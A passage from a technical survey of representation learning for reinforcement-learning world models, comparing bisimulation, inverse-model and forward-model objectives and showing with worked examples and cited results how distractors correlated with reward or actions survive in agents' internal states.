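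The same limit applies to driving. The reward in the driving test included no penalty for running a red light, so a light would matter only as a clue to what other cars will do. On an empty road, bisimulation could give red and green lights the same representation, and anyone who added a penalty later would have to retrain the encoder. The paper on VIBES accepts this limitation. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) warn in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that discarding such information could lead to unsafe decisions in situations new to the agent.

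*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfigWM, a model that takes an image and a query describing in words what matters, such as a block identified by its colour. The same image produces a different internal state for each query, without retraining.

The encoder learns from pairs of images, one with distractors and one showing the same moment without them. It predicts the features of the second image from the first image and the query. Shen and colleagues then freeze the encoder, train a forward model on its output and plan towards a goal image.

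ConfigWM was tested on versions of TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube with up to eight moving distractors that resembled the target. With eight distractors, it kept 83.8% of its success rate on clean images, while the competing world models kept 42.0%. Those models included LeWM but not SMWM, and none received the query that tells ConfigWM which object to follow, so part of its advantage may come from the query. When the query named the wrong object, ConfigWM's average success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of an agent acting at random.

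ConfigWM doesn't need reward to identify what is relevant, but its image pairs have to provide that information instead. If someone had pasted traffic lights into driving images as distractors, the encoder would learn to remove traffic lights. Shen and colleagues propose creating pairs from real videos by using one model to suggest irrelevant objects and another to paint them into the scene. This avoids labelling by hand, but what counts as irrelevant then depends on the first model.

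### When rewards are rare

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong calculate what rare rewards do to DBC. If each action has a certain outcome, the average distance between two states is

average d = average |r₁ − r₂| / (1 − γ)

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in half of its steps and 0 in the rest, with γ = 0.99. Two random steps differ in reward half the time, so the average distance is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the agent gets a reward of 1 in only one step out of 1,000, the average distance falls to about 0.2. If it has never received a reward, every distance is 0, and giving all states the same representation minimizes DBC's loss. A policy that acts on that representation cannot tell situations apart, which makes the first reward even harder to find.

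The same training can also make the internal states spread without limit. If the forward model predicts states that lie farther apart than the current ones, the target distances grow, and the encoder moves its states apart to match. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the size of the states. To counter collapse, they add an inverse model and a curiosity bonus based on prediction error.

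In one test, a small car had to climb a hill, a task in which rewards are rare to begin with. Every method without the bonus earned almost no reward. DBC with the bonus alone was unstable. Adding the cap made it succeed, and adding the inverse model made learning faster and steadier.

These repairs bring back the weaknesses of the methods they borrow from. Until the agent finds a reward, the inverse model helps the encoder keep what the agent controls, which may not include a falling fruit. The bonus counts as reward in DBC's distances, so the encoder also learns to keep whatever predicts the bonus. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong expect the bonus to fade as the forward model improves, but a television that the agent can switch on could keep it high. The agent could not trigger any of the distractors in their experiments, which were random numbers and background videos.

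*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences between observed rewards with differences between predicted ones and proves that this keeps the metric's distances from collapsing to zero. The distances may still be uninformative, because a reward model cannot learn where the reward is from data without any reward.

### Rewards that never change the decision

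Bisimulation also keeps some variables that no decision depends on. The unavoidable toll from the first section lowers the reward more on wet days, so bisimulation cannot merge wet and dry days. It must also keep dark clouds if they forecast rain, because rain will change a later toll. One remedy is to subtract the toll from the reward first, as Dietterich and colleagues do. Denoised MDPs similarly model the reward as a sum of two parts.

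Actions that no sensible agent would take cause the same problem. Suppose the penalty for steering off the road is 20 beside a ditch and 30 beside a wall. A good driver stays on the road in both places, but bisimulation treats them as different because it requires states to match under all actions, including harmful ones, as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) notes. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that two states with the same optimal value can be arbitrarily far apart. That paper introduced the version that DBC adopted, which compares states only under a given policy.

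Under a good policy, the metric can merge the ditch and the wall, but it can also merge states that require different actions. A perfect player collects the same rewards at the same times whether a fruit falls on the left or the right. The distance between the two states is then 0, although they require moves in opposite directions. Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample to inverse models has the same structure. In DBC, the network that estimates action values also trains the encoder, and this can keep the two states apart even where the metric would merge them.

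Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also find that the usual bisimulation metric cannot represent certain situations, which they attribute to an imprecise definition of the reward difference. Their revised metric starts from state-action pairs and adjusts, during training, how much present differences count relative to future ones.

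*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that policy-based bisimulation generalized poorly in its experiments. It proposes a metric that replaces the difference in reward with a difference in optimal behaviour, so two states are close if their best actions are similar now and later. This metric separates the two pieces of fruit and merges wet and dry days when only the toll differs. But it takes the optimal policy as given, so an agent that hasn't yet solved the task has to estimate that policy.

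## How distractors that go along with reward survive

Bisimulation and related methods leave out a billboard because it does not help predict reward. A distractor that is correlated with reward in the training data does help, even though it does not cause the reward. Training an encoder on reward therefore favors keeping the distractor, and the agent may do well until the correlation ends.

### When the cause is hard to see

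Suppose a car earns a reward for crossing on green and none for crossing on red, and both colours are equally common. The light causes the reward, but because the sun is low, the encoder's reading of the light matches the reward only 80% of the time. A neon sign in a shop window has no effect on the reward, but in the recorded drives it is usually lit on green and dark on red, so it matches the reward 95% of the time. Given the reward, errors in the two clues are independent.

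The best way to combine such clues is to add their log-odds, which are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the light and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the sign. The sign's log-odds are larger, so the combined prediction follows the sign whenever the two disagree. The next table compares three predictors, first on the recorded drives and then after the shop's owner starts switching the sign on and off at random.

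| What the predictor uses | Loss in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the light | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| Sign | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.16 | 95% | 50% |

More drives of the same kind or a larger network would not change this, because following the sign is the best rule for the recorded drives. If the internal state can hold only one yes-or-no fact, training keeps the sign and drops the light. If it can hold both, the light lowers the loss a little but never changes the prediction.

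With a better camera that read the light correctly 96% of the time, the reading would have log-odds of 3.18 and would outweigh the sign whenever the two disagreed. But the log-odds of independent signals add up, so several weak distractors can still outweigh a good reading. Three independent distractors that each match the reward only 80% of the time have combined log-odds of 4.16 when they agree.

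### When the data never separate cause and distractor

If the sign matched the light in every recorded drive, the data would contain only two of the four combinations, green with the sign lit and red with the sign dark. A network that used only the sign would predict the rewards as well as one that used only the light. An objective fitted to these data may keep one or both, but it cannot identify which causes the reward. What it keeps then depends on incidental details, such as which one fills more of the image.

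Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe a known case from the video game CoinRun. The agent is meant to collect a coin, but in training the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead.

Exact bisimulation would solve the problem if it had the true reward function for all four combinations of light and sign. Two states with the same light and different signs have the same rewards, so bisimulation merges them, unless the sign also helps predict the light's next colour. But a learning agent has only the rewards in its data. DBC, the training method based on bisimulation, compares rewards from pairs of recorded steps, and here an encoder that keeps only the sign can match every comparison.

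A useless dependence can also survive in varied data if it costs nothing. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes this in agents that can call tools such as a web search. The expected reward for a question x is

P(R = 1 | x) = Σ π(T | x) · P(R = 1 | x, T)

where the sum runs over the tools T. Suppose the agent answers a mathematics question correctly 90% of the time, whether it searches the web first or not. The expected reward is then 0.9 however often it searches. If some irrelevant phrase in the question has come to trigger searches, a reward that checks only the final answer gives the agent no reason to stop. Charging a small price for each search would remove the tie, but only for a habit that someone has thought to charge for.

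### A constraint that keeps the distractor

In Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), Fu and colleagues require that the distractor branch s⁻ contain no information about the reward R:

I(R; s⁻) = 0

This condition is marginal, meaning it considers s⁻ alone. A conditional version, I(R; s⁻ | s⁺) = 0, would only require that s⁻ add no information about the reward beyond what is in s⁺, the task branch that the policy uses.

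The two conditions treat the neon sign differently. The next table shows how much information the sign carries about the reward, in the same units as the prediction loss.

| View of the light | Sign alone | Sign in addition to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 0.49 | 0.34 |

If the agent sees the light perfectly, the sign is redundant, and the conditional version would allow it in the distractor branch, but the marginal condition forbids it there. Since the two branches together have to reconstruct the image, the task branch has to reconstruct the sign, and the policy receives it. Fu and colleagues designed TIA to separate features correlated with reward from distractors, so this is the intended behavior. Their adversarial loss is only one of several, though, and a weakly correlated distractor may stay in s⁻ in practice because another loss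 trains s⁻ to reconstruct the whole image.

Replacing the marginal condition with the conditional one would not be enough. If the light is hard to see, the sign adds information, so it still has to go into the task branch. If the light and the sign always match, the conditional version also allows the task branch to contain the sign and the distractor branch to contain the light. The policy would then lose the variable it needs.

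### A robot arm that spins

So far the agent has received the true reward. For many tasks nobody can write that reward down, so engineers train a network to predict it from comparisons. Someone looks at two recorded trajectories, A and B, and marks the better one. The network r is trained so that

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If the learned reward r gives B a total of 2 and A a total of 1, for example, it predicts a 73% probability that people prefer B. An agent then learns a policy from r instead of the true reward.

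In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. They recorded 324 trajectories with different mixtures of expert and random actions, and a program used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs. The inputs to r included everything the true reward depends on, plus measurements that have no effect on it.

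| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a much higher score to an arm that folded and then spun. The spinning policy received a total learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimization does not explain the spinning.

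The cause was a slight correlation in the data between high reward and high angular speed. Suppose the network adds 0.01 for each unit of speed and 0.5 for reaching the target. If speeds in the data stay below 10, the speed bonus stays below 0.1 and rarely changes a comparison. But an agent that spins at a speed of 500 gets a bonus of 5. A weak correlation can therefore dominate behaviour, because the agent looks for situations outside the data where the learned reward is high. An encoder trained by bisimulation on this learned reward would have to keep the speed, since the learned reward depends on it.

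When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements from the input, the policy for Reacher did much better, and the more of these measurements they left in, the worse it did. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the network misused a relevant measurement. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore scored a spoon 5 cm behind the mouth higher than a spoon at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

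In another test of Feeding, Tien and colleagues hid the measurements of the food, which partly determine the reward, from the reward network. Success with the learned reward fell from 97.3% with full information to 4.0%. The network relied more on the distance to the mouth and on a joint angle and two action components that have no bearing on the reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward fed the person in 99.0% of trials without seeing the food, so the missing information harmed the learned reward and not the agent's ability to act.

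A cause can also be hard to find even when all the information is available. For a robot, scratching successfully requires touching the right place, moving away from the last point of contact and limiting force. Tien and colleagues tried larger datasets and networks, but none made the reward network learn this combination. Performance rose drastically once they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

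The usual check on held-out data does not expose these errors, because those data contain the same correlations. When Tien and colleagues simulated a person who mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. In a running task, however, the learned reward was roughly right with the larger datasets. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

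### A glass of water

Chen and colleagues built tasks in which the agent controls the misleading feature. An agent carries a glass of water through a grid to a goal cell. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. On recorded walks that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts that the agent has arrived. A network can therefore learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

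Chen and colleagues assume that real datasets contain few failures, so at most 10% of their recorded walks had low returns. This leaves few examples of an agent that stands still in the wrong place. They compared the standard method with their own, IMPEC, which chooses the walks expected to reduce its uncertainty most and ranks them. Adding one walk to the ranking provides many comparisons, because a walk that is better than the tenth-best is also better than every walk below it. The table gives the average true return and its standard deviation over five runs.

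| Task | Standard method | Actively chosen pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Grid with moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Grid with lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |

The deviations are large because runs either worked or failed completely, depending on whether the network had learned to reward the goal or the water. In a separate test with 25 runs each, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), as could IMPEC's lead in each row of the table (p between 0.08 and 0.10).

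The standard method improved slowly with more data. With 900 comparisons, six times the 150 that IMPEC starts from, some runs still failed. The standard method's results became as steady as IMPEC's only at 1,500 comparisons.

### Swapping day and night

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested agents that do receive the true reward. They built four driving tasks and four robot tasks in which two features go together during training, then changed that relation for the test. In one driving task, training has many cars by day and none in the evening, and the test reverses this.

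The next table compares Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with DBC and with Ding and colleagues' method, RSC-SAC. A score of 1 equals SAC's score under training conditions.

| What goes together in training | SAC after the change | DBC before | DBC after | RSC-SAC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight and heavy traffic | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Trucks and low speed, motorcycles and high speed | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
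| Green lights and pedestrians crossing | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Another car's position and its aggressive driving | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

DBC is designed to keep only what matters for reward, yet it lost a good part of its score in every driving task. That fits the argument that bisimulation removes a correlated distractor only if it has the true reward for combinations missing from the data. The robot tasks are weak evidence about DBC, because it scored at most 0.31 in them before anything changed. The last row is also a less direct test, because the other car starts to block the agent instead of overtaking it, which is more a new behaviour than a break in an existing correlation.

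In some of these tasks both features matter. A driver needs to see both the traffic light and the pedestrian, and the policy errs when it uses one as a substitute for the other. Selecting which variables to keep cannot prevent this error. Ding and colleagues found that penalizing the number of inputs the policy uses helped when one of the correlated features was irrelevant, but not when both mattered.

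### Distractors that go along with actions

Inverse models have a parallel weakness, which Ivashkov and colleagues concede for SMWM: they can keep an uncontrollable feature that goes along with the recorded actions. In the earlier example of a driver who always obeys the light, and whose movement hides the action in a fifth of the recorded steps, this rescues the traffic light by accident. But the neon sign also goes along with the driver's actions, even if the driver never looks at it. With the same accuracies as before, the average loss of the inverse model is:

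- 0.14 if the internal state contains neither;
- 0.10 if it contains the poor reading of the light;
- 0.04 if it contains the sign;
- 0.03 if it contains both.

If the encoder's capacity is limited, training again favours the sign over the light. The encoder keeps the light only if it can read the light well or has spare capacity, so a designer can't rely on data from competent driving to preserve it.

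Actions and distractors can also be correlated because both change during an episode. The benchmark in *Discovering What You Can Control* includes signals that rise quickly at the start of each episode and then level off, much as the reward does when a robot learns to walk. These signals depend only on the time since the episode began, so they carry information about the agent's actions even though neither affects the other. The hardest version has 100 distractors, including 14 of this kind.

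*TaskSense* (2026) uses an inverse model to decide which regions of an image a world model should encode. It matches DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and does better when the images contain distractions. The paper acknowledges that the method treats whatever predicts the agent's actions as relevant to the task, and that the model may attend to the wrong features when what predicts actions differs from what matters for the task. If the model ignores the region with the traffic light, a later loss based on reward has little chance of recovering the light's colour, because the selection happens before encoding.

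Robots that copy recorded actions directly make a similar error. *InSpire* (2025) examined a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a drawer that had often appeared in training came into view, the robot headed straight for it, whatever the instruction. The paper proposes making the model answer a question about where the target is relative to the robot before the robot moves. This helps if the model can identify the target, which is a different skill from ignoring the drawer.

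Most recent tests of world models do not cover correlated distractors. The random dot in the tests of SMWM and the rectangles in those of CF-JEPA moved independently of the agent's actions, and the background videos used to test VIBES were unrelated to reward. Those robustness results therefore don't extend to distractors like the neon sign. The most direct evidence on correlated distractors still comes from work on learned rewards and from simulations whose inputs are short lists of numbers.

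### Breaking the correlation

The simplest remedy is to collect data in which the correlation varies. Suppose a second town has the same glare, but its sign matches the reward only 60% of the time. If half the data come from each town, the sign is right 77.5% of the time overall, less than the light's 80%, so the light takes precedence when the two disagree. The second town has to supply more than 43% of the data for this to happen, so adding a few unusual drives would change little.

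*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses varied data more efficiently. It builds on invariant causal prediction, which keeps the variables whose relation to the predicted quantity stays the same in every dataset. The paper predicts the next value of each state variable this way, but the same test could be applied to reward. The reading of the light would pass because it is right 80% of the time in both towns, while the sign would fail because its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, even if the second town supplies only a small share of the data. However, each drive has to be labeled with the town it comes from. If the second town also had less glare, the accuracy of the light's reading would change too, and a strict test would reject both.

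Tomar and colleagues obtain different datasets by changing the agent's policy, which can break the link between a distractor and the agent's actions. But the agent controls neither the light nor the sign, so driving differently does not change how often they match unless it drives somewhere else. The method's causal guarantee also assumes linear relations between known state variables, which images do not provide.

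Collecting new data during training does not always help either. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the learned reward had a low test error, but the policy still performed poorly. They also used a second network to estimate which region the data covered, and penalized the agent for leaving it. This made performance worse, because the agent could exploit errors in that network too.

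An engineer can get a clearer answer by switching the sign while the light stays the same and checking whether the reward changes. This is easy in a simulator, but someone must first suspect the sign and be able to change it without changing anything else. Choosing actions at random is also an intervention, and it breaks the link between actions and distractors. But it also breaks the link between actions and the traffic light, which had kept the light in the representation by accident.

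RSC-SAC creates the missing combinations artificially. For part of each training batch, it does the following:

1. It picks one variable of a recorded state at random, such as brightness.
2. It replaces the value with that of another recorded state, chosen to differ strongly in this variable and little in the others.
3. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state for the new combination. A penalty limits how many inputs the model may use for each prediction.
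4. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

This worked far better than adding random noise to the states, which lowered the score in the pedestrian task from SAC's 0.81 to between 0.47 and 0.60. Ding and colleagues also prove that, in some problems with rewards of at most 1 per step, training against arbitrary changes in the transitions earns at least T/8 less total reward over T steps than training against changes in the hidden common cause.

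The method still depends on its learned model predicting correctly for combinations that never occurred. In the traffic task that is plausible, because the positions of the cars predict collisions much more precisely than brightness does. If the distractor matched the cause exactly, the penalty could just as well remove the cause. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging values sometimes breaks real causal relations, and they tested the method only on states with few variables. The method worked when they altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but above 80% the policy became too cautious and failed everywhere.

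Removing a correlated distractor also lowers accuracy while the correlation lasts. At the crossing, an agent that ignores the sign is right 80% of the time instead of 95%. If the sign has become random with probability p, an agent that follows it is right with probability 0.95 − 0.45p, which is below 0.80 only when p exceeds one third. An agent trained for the best average result would therefore follow the sign whenever p is below one third, although half of its predictions would be wrong once the correlation broke.

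## The case for keeping everything predictable

An encoder trained on reward keeps the information that mattered for that reward in the recorded data. If running a red light carried no penalty during training, the internal state may not include the light's color when someone later introduces a penalty. One response is to keep everything that helps predict the future, because nobody knows in advance which uncontrollable variable will matter.

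Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) set similar requirements for a "faithful" world model in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. The encoder must give every state of the environment a different internal state, and the forward model must predict the internal state that the encoder produces after the real transition. The first condition doesn't depend on the task, so the same model can serve any task defined on the environment's state.

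Choosing in advance what to keep is risky. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) trains a world model to reconstruct only the parts of an image that a mask marks as relevant. If the mask misses a relevant object, the encoder can learn to drop that object.

### One state for every reward function

Rakelly and colleagues write the objective of a forward model as

J_fwd = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)

J_fwd is the uncertainty about the next internal state minus the uncertainty that remains once the current state and the action are known. If the encoder collapses, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so J_fwd is 0.

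Suppose a traffic light switches with probability 0.02 at each step and is red half the time. Knowing the current colour reduces the uncertainty about the next colour from 0.69 to 0.10. Keeping the light therefore raises J_fwd by about 0.6, although it doesn't help an inverse model that can already identify every action from the car's movement.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that every encoder that maximizes J_fwd is Q∗-sufficient for all reward functions. As in their analysis of inverse models, they assume complete data, perfectly fitted models and a reward that depends only on the state. The proof has five steps:

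1. An encoder that copies the full state S reaches J_fwd = I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t). No encoder can exceed this, because processing a variable cannot add information to it. Every maximizer therefore reaches exactly this value.
2. For such an encoder, Z_t and A_t contain as much information about S_{t+1} as S_t and A_t do.
3. The rewards from the next step onwards depend on the present only through S_{t+1}. Z_t and A_t therefore also contain all the available information about the return, which is the discounted sum of those rewards.
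4. Because no information is missing, predicting the return from the internal state gives the same probabilities as predicting it from the full state, for every action.
5. If two states share an internal state, they have the same distribution of returns for every action. An action value is the average return, so their action values are equal too.

None of these steps depends on what the reward is for, so a designer can choose it after training the encoder.

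Rakelly and colleagues note that the result can fail if the reward depends on the action. In the earlier crossing example, the light's colour doesn't help predict the next light or the car's movement. An encoder can therefore drop the light and still maximize J_fwd, even though the agent is penalized 10 for going on red. If crossing on red led to a different state from crossing on green, such as one where a fine appears on the dashboard, the colour would help predict that state and the encoder would have to keep the colour.

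The forward model also needs the action as an input. Rakelly and colleagues prove that predicting future states from the current state alone is not sufficient. They tested this in a version of *catcher* in which the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. Each action sets whether the gripper is open or closed, so under random actions its current state gives no information about its next one. An encoder trained without the actions captured whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance. The agent could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

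### What the state can leave out

A state that maximizes J_fwd can still drop noise that is independent at each step, such as the pictures on a television that shows a new random one in every frame. If the television holds each picture until the agent presses the remote, the current picture usually predicts the next one, so the state has to keep it.

Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge that J_fwd does not account for relevance to a task, so predictable distractors stay in the state. But they conjecture that no state with less information can serve every task. One argument for the conjecture is that a reward can depend on almost any predictable variable. For example, someone could pay the driver to stand still whenever a billboard shows a certain picture.

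The conjecture may be too strong for variables that only record what has just happened. Suppose a dashboard lamp lights up for one step after the driver presses a button, and neither the lamp nor the button affects anything else. The driver's action perfectly predicts whether the lamp will light up, so J_fwd requires the state to include the lamp. But even if lighting the lamp earned a reward, the driver could decide to press the button without knowing whether the lamp is lit now.

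### A few pixels against a row of trees

The proof places no limit on the size of the state. Suppose the state can hold only one yes-or-no fact, and a billboard alternates between two pictures at every step. The billboard is slightly more predictable than the traffic light, which switches with probability 0.02, so keeping the billboard gives a higher J_fwd (0.69, compared with about 0.6).

Small objects have a further disadvantage when a model learns by predicting or reconstructing images, because they cover few pixels and so add little to the error. Suppose a black-and-white image has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A lamp on the traffic light covers 4 pixels and is either off (0) or on (1). If the state doesn't record the light's colour, the best guess for each of these pixels is 0.5, so the squared error is 4 · 0.25 = 1. A row of moving trees covers 1,600 pixels.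 If the state doesn't record how far the trees have moved, each of these pixels is wrong by 0.1, so the squared error is 1,600 · 0.01 = 16.

If the state has room for one more number, recording the trees lowers the loss 16 times as much as recording the light. Recording the light would lower the loss more only if the lamp covered more than 64 pixels.

Models that reconstruct images can lose small objects. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes objects vanishing from reconstructions, especially small ones such as the ball that the agent has to catch in a cup. When driving videos replaced the plain background, DreamerV3 reproduced details of the videos and left out the agent's own body. In *catcher*, by contrast, the forward-model encoder still worked when coloured circles bounced behind the fruit. Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder with limited capacity might represent a more complex background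 instead of the fruit.

One remedy is to weight the pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action and deliberately accepts a worse picture of the background. In the example above, weighting the lamp by more than 16 would reverse the order. But the weights depend on what the current controller uses, so choosing this remedy means no longer trying to prepare for unknown tasks.

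### Predicting observations or predicting internal states

A forward model that predicts internal states doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps when observations contain noise. The researchers used simulated walking and running robots, which receive measurements such as joint angles instead of images, and added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. The simplest robots have 17 real measurements, so adding 256 random numbers made about 94% of each observation noise.

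Ni and colleagues compared three agents that learned action values from reward with the same algorithm. One had no other training signal, one also predicted its next internal state, and one also predicted the next observation. As the number of random values in the observations grew, the agent that predicted observations got worse much faster than the one that predicted internal states. Each random value had a variance of 1, so with 256 of them even the best possible prediction of the observation has an expected squared error of 256. The agent that predicts internal states can avoid this error if its encoder drops the random values.

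The agent that learned from reward alone did even worse than the one that predicted observations, although it never had to predict the noise. On the four-legged robot Ant, all three agents performed much worse with 128 random numbers.

The added numbers were independent at each step, so a state maximizing J_fwd can drop them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about moving scenery, which a forward model can predict. The ranking also depends on the task. In 20 small grid worlds with rare rewards and no added noise, predicting observations worked better than predicting internal states. Ni and colleagues recommend predicting internal states when observations are noisy and predicting observations when rewards are rare.

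### When little of the image moves

LeWM, which predicts internal states and has no decoder, can also lose small objects. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, from October 2026, introduces SLIM, a set of simulated tasks in which a disc moves to a coloured zone or pushes one of several small objects into it. The disc covers about 0.2% of the image. LeWM succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T, which has a single large block, but in 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. A hand-written controller that knew the true positions succeeded in 82% of SLIM trials, so most of the tasks were solvable.

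The tests suggest that the encoder is the problem. A separate network that estimated the disc's position from the internal state had an average error of 163 pixels in a scene 512 pixels wide, while always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165. The forward model's predictions also hardly changed with the action.

The proposed explanation is that the moving bodies contribute so little to the prediction loss that the encoder drops them. The forward model can then predict the next state by copying the current one. SIGReg, LeWM's protection against collapse, makes the internal states vary but doesn't determine which information they contain.

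A lack of space in the internal state is an unlikely cause. The state has 192 numbers, while the positions of the disc and at most six objects need only 14. An encoder with four times as many parameters still produced a state that was almost insensitive to actions.

Adding an inverse model during training raised the success rate from 0.3% to 35%. The position error fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15 for the objects. When the inverse model was trained on shuffled actions, the success rate was only 0.2%, so the improvement came from information about the actions and not from the extra network. Most successes came from moving the disc to a zone, which worked in 99% of trials. The three levels that required pushing an object had success rates of 24%, 16% and 0%.

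The next table shows what happened when the scene itself changed. Each row comes from one training run per model.

| Scene | Share of the image that changes per step | LeWM | LeWM with an inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Objects twice as wide | 0.36% | 0% | 34% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster disc | 1.10% | 10% | 56% |
| Lighter objects, largest disc | 1.65% | 53% | 60% |

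Making the objects larger did not help, because the disc still rarely hit them and they stayed where they were. LeWM improved only when more of the image responded to the agent's actions. How often an object changes therefore matters as well as its size, so the simple pixel count above captures only part of the problem with a traffic light, which is small and changes rarely.

The repair gives no direct reason to keep such a light, because an inverse model doesn't need it. But the repair doesn't remove everything uncontrollable. In a further test, a network had to turn the repaired internal state and a sentence naming a zone by its colour into a goal for the planner. The disc reached the right zone in 53% of trials, compared with 12% for the best policy that ignored the goal, so the state must have contained some information about where the zones were. The agent can't influence the zones,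 but they never move. Nothing in SLIM both changes independently of the agent and determines which action is best.

### An optimum that training may not reach

The proof for J_fwd applies to encoders that maximize it exactly. LeWM's training objective is similar, because SIGReg keeps the internal states varied and the forward loss makes them predictable, but it is not the same as J_fwd. Even if an objective has the right optimum, training might not find it.

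Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied this problem with no information missing from the input. In their task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They passed the true positions and velocities through up to three layers of an exactly invertible nonlinear function before giving them to LeWM, so the input always contained the complete state. LeWM solved the task with no layers or one layer, and failed with two or three. As they added layers, the forward model's predictions became less accurate. A separate network also recovered the cart's and pole's positions from the internal state less accurately with two layers than with one.

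Good performance doesn't prove that a model has kept everything predictable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from reward without reconstructing images. Both could solve their tasks even when their forward models predicted poorly just a few steps ahead. Training on reward may let such agents rely on shortcuts that work for one task but don't help when the state is meant to serve tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

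The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that reproducing exact pixels shouldn't be a world model's final goal, but that reconstructions help to trace what its internal state has lost. An object as small as a traffic light barely affects the average error. In the example with the trees, a reconstruction that is perfect except for the lamp has an average squared error of only 0.00024 per pixel. To find out whether the state contains the light, an engineer has to measure the error on the lamp's own pixels or train a separate network to read its colour.

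## The case for separating the two parts and using both

An internal state that has to hold everything predictable may miss a traffic light among moving trees, and an inverse model may not need the light at all. The fourth answer is to divide the state into one part for what the agent's actions influence and another for the rest of the moving scene, and to give the policy both. On this view, controllability is useful for organising the state but is a poor basis for deciding what to delete from it.

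Dividing the state reduces the number of predictions a planner has to make. The future of the agent's car depends on the plan, so a planner that compares 256 plans over 32 steps has to make 8,192 predictions for it. A traffic light on a timer has the same future under every plan, so 32 predictions are enough, and the planner can make them before it chooses an action. *CF-JEPA* also divides its state but plans on the controllable part alone, so it never uses a forecast of things like the light.

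### Forecasting the traffic before acting

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, rebuilt the Dreamer world model around this idea. Their model has three branches:

- an action-conditioned branch, which predicts the controllable part c of the state from its past and the action, p(c_{t+1} | c_t, a_t);
- an action-free branch, which predicts the uncontrollable part u from its past alone, p(u_{t+1} | u_t);
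- a static branch, which takes the unchanging background from the first few frames.

Four training signals shape the branches:

1. An inverse model predicts the actions from c alone.
2. Each branch draws an image, and learned masks combine the three images into one that should match the camera's.
3. The action-conditioned branch has to draw from a forecast of c, while the action-free branch draws from a u that already takes the current frame into account. This handicap discourages the first branch from taking over the whole image.
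4. A reward model predicts the reward. For driving, it uses both c and u.

Before each action, the agent rolls u forward over a window of τ steps. An attention mechanism then compares c with every u in the window and adds a weighted average of them to c:

e_t = softmax(c_t · u_{t:t+τ}) · u_{t:t+τ} + c_t

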